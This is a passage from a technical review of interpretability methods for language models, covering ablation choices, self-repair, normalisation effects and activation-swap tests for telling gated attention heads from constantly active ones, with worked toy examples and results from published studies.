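where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. There is no general formula for $a^*$, so researchers search for it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts the search from the average output on the task and runs it for up to 1,000 steps.

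Li and Janson argue that an ablation can do damage in two ways. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers need. Spoofing inserts wrong information, either because the new value resembles the output for a different input or because it clashes with the rest of the network in a way that never occurred in training. They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage than the optimal constant, so any damage beyond that amount comes from spoofing.

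Indirect object identification is a standard test for GPT-2 Small. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. On this test, replacing the median component's output with the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 17.7% as much as resampling it and 33.0% as much as replacing it with its mean. Most of the damage from zeroing a typical component therefore came from the choice of zero and not from the loss of information.

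A component with a constant output carries no information about the input, so optimal ablation does no damage, even if the network depends heavily on the constant. Zero ablation tests whether the network relies on the output, while mean and optimal ablation test whether it relies on how the output varies.

### A steady component and a switched one

This example compares two components in a neutral context and in one that contains the trigger. Component T is tonically active, so it always outputs 2, but its gain is 0 in the neutral context and 1.5 in the trigger context. Component G is gated, so its output is 0 in the neutral context and 2 in the trigger context, while its gain is always 1.5.

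| | T, neutral | T, trigger | G, neutral | G, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gain | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Change under zero ablation | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Change under mean ablation, equal mix | 0 | 0 | +1.5 | −1.5 |

Zero ablation gives the same result for T and G. Mean ablation separates them if the average is taken over equal numbers of neutral and trigger contexts. T's average is 2, so replacing its output with the average changes nothing. G's average is 1, which is too high in the neutral context and too low in the trigger context.

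The two changes for G add up to zero, so a researcher who averages them over the whole sample will conclude that G does nothing. Reporting each context separately or averaging the absolute change avoids this.

Mean ablation also holds G at 1, a value it never has in normal use. This makes no difference in this linear example, but in a real network an intermediate value could have effects that neither 0 nor 2 has. Resampling inserts only values that occur in normal use. In the trigger context, it sets G's output to 2 half of the time, which changes nothing, and to 0 the other half, which causes a change of −3. The average change is still −1.5, but estimating it well takes many draws.

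Replacing a component's output with the optimal constant can change the readout most in a context where the component is off. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) derives this constant for a loss that is roughly quadratic, as an average of the outputs weighted by the curvature of the loss, minus a correction for its slope. If the loss is the squared change in the readout, the weights are the squared gains and the correction disappears. Suppose that G's gain in the neutral context is 0.5 instead of 1.5. The optimal constant becomes 1.8, close to the output in the trigger context, where an error of a given size changes the readout more. Using it changes the readout by +0.9 in the neutral context, where G is off, and by only −0.3 in the trigger context. Optimal ablation is therefore a good measure of how much a component's variation matters overall, but a poor guide to when the component is on.

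### When every prompt meets the condition

Mean ablation fails if every prompt in the sample contains the trigger. G's average is then 2, so the replacement changes nothing and G looks exactly like T. This mistake is easy to make because researchers usually study a task on prompts made for that task. In the Mary-and-John test, for example, every prompt repeats a name, so a head that switches on for repeated names could have the same output on every prompt.

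An unbalanced sample causes a milder version of the problem. If a share $p$ of the prompts contains the trigger, mean ablation changes G's readout by $+3p$ in the neutral context and $-3(1-p)$ in the trigger context. With $p = 0.95$, the changes are +2.85 and −0.15, so G seems to matter mainly on neutral text.

Averaging only over prompts without the condition fixes this. G's replacement is then 0, so ablating G removes 3 in the trigger context and nothing in the neutral one. T's replacement is still 2, so ablating T removes nothing in either context. This test separates the two components more clearly than an average over an equal mix, but it requires guessing the condition.

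Dahiya and Blondin (2026) used an average of this kind in *Copying Before Suppression*. For a period early in training, Pythia models (a family of open models with published training checkpoints) score the repeated name, "John", above the correct one. The researchers selected heads that seemed to cause this and replaced each head's output at the last token with its average over similar prompts. These prompts repeated no name and used different names and sentence templates from those in the test. The correct name's score relative to the repeated one rose in all four models, by 0.18 to 0.80 logits.

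This shows that the heads' output on a particular prompt was harmful, but not that a repeated name switches the heads on. The heads copy names. When Dahiya and Blondin changed the information that the heads read at the first mention of the name, the heads' output followed the new name. Replacing that output with an average over many prompts therefore removed the identity of the name along with any effect of the repetition. To isolate the repetition, the control prompts would have to match the test prompts in everything else.

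If the condition is unknown, the most common value of the output may be a better replacement than the average. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, call this method peak ablation. They suggest that each unit has a default level that it leaves only when it detects something relevant. The units they plotted were single coordinates of the heads' outputs. Most had values centred on zero, but a minority did not, and one had two peaks, both away from zero. In Mistral 7B, replacing a random half of these coordinates reduced next-token accuracy from 60.1% to 51.3% with the peak value, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. Resampling from random text reduced it to 27.0% or less.

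For a component like G that is on in 10% of the sample, the mean output is 0.2, but the peak of the distribution (the most common value) is 0, its resting level. Peak ablation then gives the same result as ablating with the average over prompts without the trigger. This method fails when the component is on in most of the sample, because the peak is then the "on" value.

### Splitting the effect by context

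Many studies report an ablation's effect as a single average over all inputs. Liu and Chu (2026) show in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* how much this average can hide. Entrainment is a model's tendency to repeat what is in its prompt. For example, if the sentence "Paris is part of France." comes before a question about Tokyo, the model becomes more likely to answer with that sentence.

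To find the heads responsible, Liu and Chu trained an on/off mask for each of 16 kinds of fact, such as which country a city is in. Training favored masks that switched off few heads and made the model prefer its own earlier answer over the sentence in the prompt. They kept the heads that at least 8 of the 16 masks switched off, which were 2% to 4% of all heads in the six models tested. Zeroing these shared heads cut the average entrainment score from 2.02 to 1.11, while zeroing the same number of random heads left it at 2.01.

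They measured accuracy both with and without a distracting sentence in the prompt. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

| Heads set to zero | Question alone | After a distracting sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared entrainment heads | −2.3 | +3.8 |
| Same number of random heads | −4.1 | −1.8 |
| Heads found for that kind of fact | −6.8 | +1.4 |

The effect of removing the shared heads differs by 6.1 points between the two kinds of prompt, compared with 2.3 points for random heads. Averaging over both kinds would hide this difference, and removing the shared heads would seem to help by less than one point. Removing random heads hurt performance on plain questions more than removing the shared heads did, so the loss there doesn't show that the shared heads do anything useful on those questions.

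The split shows that the effect depends on the context, but not why. The heads may be idle when there is no sentence to copy, or they may write much the same vector on every prompt and matter only when a distracting sentence is present. Zeroing would give this result in both cases. Replacing the heads' output after a distracting sentence with their average output on plain questions could distinguish the two. This should reduce entrainment about as much as zeroing does if the heads are gated, and change it very little if their output is steady.

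### One gate per head for a whole dataset

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) developed a softer form of zero ablation that covers all heads at once. They multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and adjust the gates so that the model predicts the text of a dataset as well as possible. An unimportant head's gate could end up at any value in that range, so they fit the gates twice, once with a slight push towards 1 and once towards 0.

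A head is facilitating if its gate stays high when pushed towards 0, interfering if its gate stays low when pushed towards 1, and irrelevant if its gate follows the push in both cases. In four Llama 3 models, about 63% of heads were irrelevant on a set of syntax questions and 65% on common-sense questions. On mathematical reasoning, only 39% were irrelevant and 53% were facilitating.

These labels describe a head's effect across a whole dataset, so a head that helps on half of the prompts and does equal harm on the other half could count as irrelevant. The gate has the same value at every token of every prompt, so it can't show whether the head itself switches on and off. With a gate of $c$, T and G each contribute $3c$ in the trigger context and 0 in the neutral context. They therefore behave identically at every gate setting, and both count as facilitating.

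The labels also depend on which other heads remain. Nam and colleagues repeated the fitting with ten random seeds, and 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one run. But in most models, fewer than 5% were facilitating in every run on syntax or common sense. The researchers conclude that a model contains several groups of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that each run finds one of them. The inputs were the same in every run, so this variation is not evidence of gating.

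A contrastive version of the method compares two contexts. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct simple word tasks, using either ten worked examples or a written instruction. They fitted one set of gates to preserve performance in one format and destroy it in the other, then tested the gates on a task left out of the fitting. When the task was to make singular nouns plural, gates fitted to preserve the example format reduced accuracy from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with an instruction. Some heads are therefore necessary for one format but not the other. However, the gates shrink outputs towards zero, so a constantly active head that matters only when there is an instruction would also fit this description.

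### Self-repair

All of these tests assume that the rest of the network behaves the same when one component changes, but often it doesn't. Later components may make up for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Wang and colleagues described the best-known case in 2022, when they mapped the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses for the Mary-and-John task. When they removed the three "name mover" heads, which help write the correct name to the output, other heads wrote the name more strongly. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this again and found that removing the name movers cut the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight backup heads compensated.

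Self-repair can make a steady component look context-dependent. Suppose a head adds 2 logits on both code and prose, and a backup can replace it fully on prose but not at all on code. Zeroing the head then removes 2 logits on code and none on prose. The downstream gain on prose is zero because it includes the responses of all later components, but the head's output is still used there. The contexts differ only in whether a backup is available. Mean ablation avoids this problem if the head's output is constant, because replacing the output with its mean changes nothing and so triggers no repair.

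Wang's team suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that had been trained without dropout. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time while the model completed 1,209 factual statements. A later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, lowered it less. Together, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle layers, where the effect was strongest.

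The study includes a toy model that separates these two responses. The output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ is the component under test and $f$ is a later one. With erasure, $f = -x$, so $y$ is 0 with or without $x$. With true repair, $f$ is 0 in the intact model and takes the value $x$ would have had only if $x$ is missing. Ablating $x$ leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases, but the later component is active before the ablation only in the erasure case.

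Copy suppression is a form of erasure. Two heads in GPT-2 Small, L10H7 and L11H10, lower the score of a token that the model is about to copy from earlier in the text. If the heads that promote the token are removed, these two heads suppress it less, so its score falls by less than the promoting heads contributed. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), L11H10 also suppresses a token less when L10H7 has already lowered its score, so removing L10H7 makes L11H10 suppress more. This path through L11H10 accounts for up to half of L10H7's indirect effect.

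In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the effect in single heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was common in the later layers of several models, but it varied so much between tokens that they doubted there was a single explanation.

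Part of it comes from normalisation. The model divides the residual stream by a number $S$, proportional to the stream's length, before it computes the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so $S$ falls to a smaller value $S'$ and everything left in the stream counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S$ falls by about 2%, the logit changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$. Normalisation has restored nearly 40% of the loss, although no other component has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that across many layers this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they treat the figure as a rough indication.

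The result also depends on the type of ablation. Among the 2% of tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, $S$ fell on 91% under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation.

Much of the remaining repair came from a few neurons in the last MLP layer. Most of these had been cancelling part of the head's output and did so less once the head was ablated. The neurons differed from prompt to prompt. For one head, no single neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

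### Switched on by the loss, or active all along?

By 2024, researchers had found later components that were already active, but it was still unclear whether any backup component was idle until the loss of another component switched it on. Removing a head completely can't settle this because it gives only two data points, before and after, and both a switch and a gradual response can fit them.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, changed the signal in steps instead. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and in each model found one or two neurons that accounted for just over half of the verdict. They then set these neurons to a series of values determined by a dose $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ a neuron has its normal value, at $\lambda = -1$ it has its value for the matching statement with the opposite answer, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is halfway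 between. They measured how much later components contributed to the verdict at each dose. If losing the signal switched a later component on, that component's contribution would stay flat and then rise. If the component had been responding to the signal all along, its contribution would change steadily.

They found steady changes. The contribution $E$ followed a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

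with a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 later components. In 52 of these the slope was negative, so the component worked against the signal. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In Gemma 2 9B, one such neuron contributed −2.1 to the verdict in the intact model and +3.9 once the researchers had weakened and then reversed the signal. Anyone who saw only the end point might call this a backup that had switched on, but the neuron had been active from the start.

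The dose scale also shows what zero ablation can do to a component whose resting level isn't zero. The dose for any replacement $v$ is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(\mu - v)}{a(x') - a(x)}$$

where $a(x)$ and $a(x')$ are the neuron's values on the statement and on its opposite, and $\mu$ is the midpoint between them. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. Setting it to zero on a true statement is a dose of −2, which makes the statement look more false than an actual false statement. Setting it to zero on a false statement is a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal that the researcher meant to remove. The average, 2, removes the signal in both cases.

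The result covers one task, read at one token, and only components that the researchers chose because their output weights promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsehood. Five doses are enough to show that a response is smooth, but not enough to rule out a gentle curve. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the ten heads in the Mary-and-John circuit that their intervention could reach. Seven responded in a straight line with a negative slope, but the other three could still include a switch.

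Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads of the same circuit as dormant. They proved that, in the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect (zero) as an irrelevant component. Their method therefore measures the effect of removing each head twice, once with the name movers present and once with them gone, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. The chance that one of the eight known backups ranked above a randomly chosen other head was 94%, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

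Their own measurements suggest that the backups as a group were not dormant. The eight heads together contributed 0.57 logits directly in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers were removed. Their contribution rose step by step as the researchers removed more name movers. This looks more like Ahmad's sloping line than a switch, although the eight heads could include one or two that were idle. Rushing and Nanda had already seen the backup heads move names on ordinary text, so the condition that raises their output occurs naturally, not only under ablation.

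It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As more heads were removed, the backup response grew and the strength of copy suppression fell almost to zero, so suppression had been active in the intact model. The study then left the retrieval heads in place and removed only their direct input to selected later heads. On average, the backup heads' contribution hardly changed or fell slightly. Evidently, at least part of the signal they respond to reaches them through other components.

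Estimates of how much normalisation matters also differ. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to it. In Gong's experiments, the known backups kept about 80% of their growth with normalisation held fixed. Both figures give normalisation a smaller role than Rushing and Nanda's 30% might suggest, but the three studies measured different things. Moving one or two neurons between their natural values probably changes the length of the residual stream much less than deleting a whole head does.

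Holding later components at their normal outputs during an ablation shows how much of the result depends on their response to it. After Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, holding the known backups fixed caused a further drop of 0.57 logits. For a head that seems to matter only on code, running the same test on prose would show whether the model has a substitute for that head on prose.

### Effects that run through normalisation

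A component can also act mainly through normalisation. Direct logit attribution, a common shortcut, estimates a component's contribution by multiplying its output by the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into logits. It usually holds the normalisation constant. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues studied a group of neurons that matter even though this method puts their contribution close to zero.

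These entropy neurons include the one in GPT-2 Medium that Gurnee and colleagues found to lower the model's certainty through normalisation. In GPT-2 Small, such neurons write almost entirely in about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions, and the unembedding matrix maps those directions to almost nothing. Their output still makes the stream longer, so normalisation shrinks all the logits by about the same factor. If the stream has a length of 10 and a neuron adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it, the new length is about 11.2. A 4-logit lead then shrinks to about 3.6. The most likely token stays the same, but the model is less confident.

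Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's value with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, first letting the normalisation factor vary and then holding it constant. For 100 random neurons, the two changes in loss did not differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons, the change was much smaller with the factor held constant, in some cases only a small fraction of the change with the factor free to vary. They also found entropy neurons in six other models, including Llama 2 7B.

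Earlier researchers had speculated that these neurons add a constant bias to the residual stream. If their values were constant, mean ablation would have changed nothing, because it replaces each value with the average. The loss did change, so their activity must vary between tokens. For example, in text that repeats an earlier passage, they make the model less confident in its prediction of the next token, which limits the loss when the prediction is wrong.

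The gain of entropy neurons also depends on the context, because the same added vector lengthens a short residual stream proportionally more than a long one. An entropy neuron is therefore likely a mixed case, where both the output and the gain vary. Rushing and Nanda recommend holding normalisation fixed during ablations to avoid one source of self-repair, but this would remove most of an entropy neuron's effect. Running each ablation with and without fixed normalisation shows how much of the result depends on normalisation.

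## Swapping activations between contexts to find where the switch is

Ablation can distinguish a gated component from a constantly active one, but only if the replacement value comes from a suitable sample of inputs. An activation swap takes the replacement from a run in the other context. For the code head in Llama 2-7B, this means inserting its output on code into a run on prose, and vice versa.

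### The two-by-two test

The test uses two runs, one on a neutral input and one on an input that contains the trigger. Each run can receive the component's output from either run, which gives four combinations. For each combination, the table shows what the steady component (T) and the gated component (G) from the ablation example contribute to the readout.

| Run | Output taken from | Contribution of T | Contribution of G |
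|---|---|---|---|
| neutral | neutral | 0 | 0 |
| neutral | trigger | 0 | 3 |
| trigger | neutral | 3 | 0 |
| trigger | trigger | 3 | 3 |

Inserting the trigger-run output into the neutral run adds 3 for G but changes nothing for T, whose output is 2 in both runs. The reverse swap removes 3 for G and also leaves T unchanged. T's contribution therefore depends on the run that receives its output, while G's depends on the run its output came from.

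The two swaps also have names. A component's trigger-run output is sufficient if inserting it into the neutral run produces the behaviour, and necessary if replacing it in the trigger run removes the behaviour. Both are usually matters of degree. If $\Delta o$ is the change in output from neutral to trigger, and $g_n$ and $g_t$ are the gains in the two runs, then to first order

$$\text{sufficiency} \approx g_n\cdot\Delta o \qquad\qquad \text{necessity} \approx g_t\cdot\Delta o$$

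The average of necessity and sufficiency is $\bar g\cdot\Delta o$, the part of the difference between contexts that comes from the change in output. In the earlier example, the head's output is 4 on code and 2 on prose, with gains of 0.5 and 0.25. Necessity is 1 logit and sufficiency is 0.5, so the average is 0.75 logits, half of the 1.5-logit difference.

Swaps don't measure the other half, which comes from the change in gain. Finding no effect from either swap is therefore consistent with T, but also with a component whose output later layers never use. Zeroing the output in the trigger run distinguishes the two, because it removes 3 for T and nothing for the unused component.

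The choice of neutral input determines what a swap can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Swaps with a prompt about the Louvre find the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while swaps with an Italian translation find the parts that handle the language. A swap can't detect anything that responds equally to the two prompts being swapped. Code and prose differ in so many ways that a successful swap between them would show that the head is gated, but little about what gates it. Two versions of one passage that differ by a single bracket would be more informative, and their tokens would line up, so each position would have a clear counterpart in the other run.

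### Why one direction is not enough

Swapping in only one direction can make a gated component look like T. Suppose component M's output rises from 0 in the neutral run to 2 in the trigger run, and its gain rises from 0 to 1.5. Inserting M's trigger-run output into the neutral run changes nothing, just as with T. Only the reverse swap, which removes 3 from the trigger run, reveals the gating. A backup component can instead hide gating from the reverse swap. If another component fully replaces G whenever G's output drops, inserting G's neutral-run output into the trigger run has no effect, although inserting G's trigger-run output into the neutral run still adds 3.

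*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes such cases as logic gates. In its toy model, two heads each send a constant 1 to a unit that computes a function of the sum $x$. $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ gives an AND gate, which needs both heads, and $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ gives an OR gate, which needs only one. For an additive combination, the function is $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and the second head sends 1.5 instead of 1.

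| Combination | Removing one head when both are on | Restoring one head when both are off |
|---|---|---|
| AND | −1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | +1 |
| additive | −1 or −1.5 | +1 or +1.5 |

Most automated searches for important components only remove things from a working run, so they tend to miss OR gates. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 Small both by removing connections and by restoring them. They labelled a connection AND if only removal found it, OR if only restoration did, and additive if both did. As a check, they removed one or two connections leading into the same component. The second removal made little further difference for AND gates, while the first did little for OR gates. For additive combinations, removing two connections did much more damage than removing one.

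On the Mary-and-John task, the AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For example, induction heads needed input both from heads that detect repeated tokens and from heads that attend to the previous token. The OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, as expected of backups.

The labels are less reliable than the toy model suggests. If one search keeps more connections than the other, some additive connections get the wrong label, so Chen and colleagues kept about the same number from each. The mix of labels still depended heavily on the search method. One method produced nearly equal numbers of the three types, while another produced mostly additive connections.

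The labels also depend on the pair of inputs. Suppose the behaviour requires both G and T (an AND gate). T has the same output in both runs, so swapping in G's output alone is enough to produce the behaviour in the neutral run. A swap identifies what has to change between two particular inputs, which can be much less than everything the behaviour requires.

### Where a head attends and what it reads there

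A head's output can change because the head attends to different tokens or because those tokens carry different information. Swapping only the attention weights between contexts tests for the first cause, and swapping only the value vectors tests for the second.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) examines heads that strongly influence which answer option a model chooses, mostly by copying whichever option they attend to. The study inserted these heads' attention weights from a run without persuasion into a run with persuasive text, keeping the values from the persuasive run. The results support the view that a major way persuasion works is by changing where these heads attend. Such a head may look constant if only the norm of its output is measured, even though its output along a particular answer's direction switches.

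Attention weights depend on the query at the current token and the keys at earlier ones. If swapping the query reproduces the change, the switch is at the current token, either where its activations enter the head or before that. If swapping the keys reproduces it, the switch is at an earlier token, as in the memory task of Traylor and colleagues, where a changed key kept the head from reading an entry. If only swapping both together reproduces it, the head is detecting a match between the current token and an earlier one.

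Key swaps require care in current models. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, four heads share each set of keys, so replacing the keys would affect all four. The researchers instead recomputed one head's attention scores from its own query and the image keys from the other run, leaving its scores for text tokens unchanged. They swapped the query only after the model had normalised it and encoded its position. A swap at a few tokens still changes the attention weights on the others, because the weights must add up to one.

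Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, located a switch almost entirely in the match between query and key. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, in separate prompts, whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red. Much the same kind of information left the "banana" token in both prompts, but different heads carried it. The heads they call concordance heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and discordance heads did so when they clashed.

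In the yellow prompt, the researchers then reduced a learned feature for "yellow" and added one for "red", but only in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The value vectors had not changed, so the switch was in the attention. The result shows that the match can control the answer, but the effect may be larger or smaller in normal use because the researchers scaled features up and down instead of inserting a natural query.

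### Relays

A component can pass every test so far and still not contain the switch. Suppose an earlier component E detects the trigger and G doubles E's output, so that when the trigger appears, E's output goes from 0 to 1 and G's from 0 to 2. Swapping G's output gives the full effect in both directions, although G would respond to any input that makes E respond.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain why restoring behaviour is especially prone to this error. A late layer's output already reflects the computation in all earlier layers, so inserting it can restore the behaviour without any other change. In their invented example, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". Inserting the neuron's output into a run on random words is enough to restore "Prize", but inserting the head's output isn't, because the neuron also needs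 "Peace". A researcher who tested only sufficiency would find the neuron and miss the head that supplies half of its input.

Measuring the later component's output as well as the readout solves this problem. If inserting E's trigger-run output into the neutral run makes G switch on, the switch is at E or before it. Holding G at its neutral output during the same swap then shows how much of E's effect passes through G. In this example, the whole effect of 3 disappears. If part of it remained, E would have another route to the readout.

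A similar test swaps activations along a single path. In an ordinary swap, every later component receives the changed output, but in a path swap only one does, and the rest receive the original. Heimersheim and Nanda use path swaps to distinguish two arrangements that look identical under an ordinary swap. Component A may affect the readout only through component B, or it may act on the readout directly while B reads A's output and strengthens or weakens the result.

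Knowing the size of the full effect helps when looking for its parts. *Whose Effect Is It?* proves that replacing the residual stream at every position of one layer has exactly the same effect as replacing the input, provided the two texts line up. Swapping a single position may have a much smaller effect. In one example, two film reviews differed in an adjective and a verb. Replacing the state at either word in an early layer moved the answer only about half as far as replacing the whole layer, so neither word alone was the switch.

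Later heads can also compensate for a swap, as they do for an ablation. Kamath and colleagues saw this when Haiku repeated the name "Sally" after a second mention of "Aunt". To stop the repetition, they had to change the keys read by 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, changing the keys for fewer than half as many heads was enough. They suspect that other heads normally start attending to the name when the first ones stop.

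### A head on the way to refusal

Swaps can detect a head whose effect is consistent but tiny, and it is unclear what to call such a head. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) studied how a model gets from detecting sensitive content to refusing a request. For Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the main measurements used 120 pairs, each consisting of a politically sensitive prompt and a matched control.

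The readout wasn't refusal itself. Frank took the start of the model's answer to the control prompt and measured how unlikely the model found that same text after each of the two prompts. Let $\ell(s)$ be the average negative log-probability per token after the sensitive prompt and $\ell(c)$ the same after the control. For a head $h$,

$$N = \ell(s) - \ell(s;\,h\leftarrow c) \qquad\qquad S = \ell(c;\,h\leftarrow s) - \ell(c)$$

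where the arrow means that the head's output comes from the other prompt. $N$ measures necessity and $S$ sufficiency, and dividing by $\ell(s)-\ell(c)$ turns them into shares of the total gap.

Of the ten heads tested, head 17 in layer 17 had the strongest joint result, with a necessity of 1.13% and a sufficiency of 0.34%. Frank made 10,000 versions of the data by randomly flipping the signs of the effects for each pair, and none matched the original product of necessity and sufficiency. The head ranked only 292nd of 1,152 by its direct contribution to the output, so a search based on that measure would have missed it.

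The head's attention is consistent with a switch, since it concentrated on the relevant word in sensitive prompts but went to punctuation in controls with the same syntax. When Frank set the head's output to zero, five of six later heads contributed less towards refusal and the sixth contributed more. In a smaller check on 20 pairs, removing this head weakened later heads by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for random heads at similar depths and 7.7% for the strongest random head. Zeroing the output can't distinguish a gated head from a constantly active one, so replacing it with the head's output on the control prompt would be a better test.

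Frank found candidates in two other models by the same procedure, Phi-4-mini from Microsoft and Gemma-2-2B from Google.

| Model | Candidate gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

If the first-order formulas hold, the ratio of necessity to sufficiency equals the ratio of the gains in the two contexts. In Qwen, the same change in a head's output would then have about three times as much effect in a sensitive prompt as in a control. The effect would be about six times as large in Gemma and about equal in Phi. The Qwen and Gemma heads would be mixed cases, with both output and gain depending on the context.

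Phi refused all 30 requests both with and without the candidate gate. In a separate test with human labels, it refused 33 of 33 requests with the head and 32 of 33 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The Qwen head can reasonably be called "gated", since its output differs between contexts in a way that affects the readout. Calling it a "gate" implies that it controls whether the later process starts, and 0.34% is very little control. Redundancy doesn't obviously explain the small numbers. If several heads were interchangeable, as in an OR gate, any one of them should be nearly sufficient. If all of them were required, as in an AND gate, each should be highly necessary. Low necessity and sufficiency look more like many small contributions that add up, although compensation by later components could also shrink both values. Frank describes the head as an upstream trigger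 in a distributed process, not a self-contained switch. Even "trigger" seems too strong for the Qwen head, because the random sign flips show only that its effect is very unlikely to be a fluke, not that it is large enough to start anything.

There may also be better candidates. Frank ran the swaps on only ten Qwen heads, chosen because weakening a particular direction in their output had the largest effects. This head ranked sixth by that measure. A head that responds to the trigger mainly in other directions would not have been tested. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, two ways of choosing candidates led to different heads, with necessities of 1.3% and 2.0%, but the second head's sufficiency was slightly negative.

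### Gate heads and router heads

The name fits better in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a model can report a change made to its internal activations. Each prompt lists ten labelled words. An "injected" run adds a vector for some concept to the hidden state at one of the words, and a "clean" run adds nothing. The model has to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". Both runs use the same text, so every position lines up and the injection is the only difference, which is close to ideal for swapping activations.

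The three models named the right position in 44% to 66% of injected runs, compared with 10% for guessing. Random vectors of the same size produced no more position reports than clean runs did, so the models seem to have learned to respond to something more specific than a disturbance.

The researchers trained an on/off mask to select 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers. Swapping the outputs of these heads together had the largest effect on whether the model reported any position. The researchers also swapped heads one at a time and found one or two "router heads" in a later layer that mattered most for naming the correct position. They made all swaps at the last token of the prompt.

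They then tested all four combinations, taking each group's outputs from either a clean or an injected run. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model reported a position, right or wrong.

| Starting run | Gate heads | Router heads | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | clean | 10.6 | 37.2 | 12.2 |
| clean | clean | injected | 14.1 | 42.7 | 9.8 |
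| clean | injected | clean | 36.2 | 67.7 | 42.7 |
| clean | injected | injected | 50.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| injected | clean | clean | 16.6 | 38.6 | 20.6 |
| injected | clean | injected | 23.7 | 46.1 | 26.3 |
| injected | injected | clean | 50.7 | 68.4 | 61.8 |
| injected | injected | injected | 62.3 | 74.7 | 76.2 |

The report rate mostly follows the gate heads' outputs. Changing these from clean to injected raises the rate by 26 to 52 points, whatever the other conditions. Changing the starting run while keeping both groups of heads the same raises it by at most 19 points. This is G's pattern, not T's, and the effects are far larger than the refusal head's. They are larger partly because Zou and colleagues swapped 32 heads at once. But random sets of 32 heads from the same layers had smaller effects, so the number of heads alone doesn't explain the difference.

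In the table's results for Gemma's clean run, injecting the gate outputs adds 30.5 points and injecting the router outputs subtracts 2.4, but injecting both adds 49.5, which resembles an AND gate. Qwen shows a weaker version of the same pattern, and in Llama the effects add up.

Holding the router heads fixed shows how much of the gate heads' effect depends on them. Injecting gate outputs into clean runs raised Gemma's report rate to 62.6% when the router heads were free to respond, but only to 42.7% when they were held at their clean outputs, so about 40% of the increase depended on the router heads. In Llama, holding the router heads fixed made a difference of less than 2 points.

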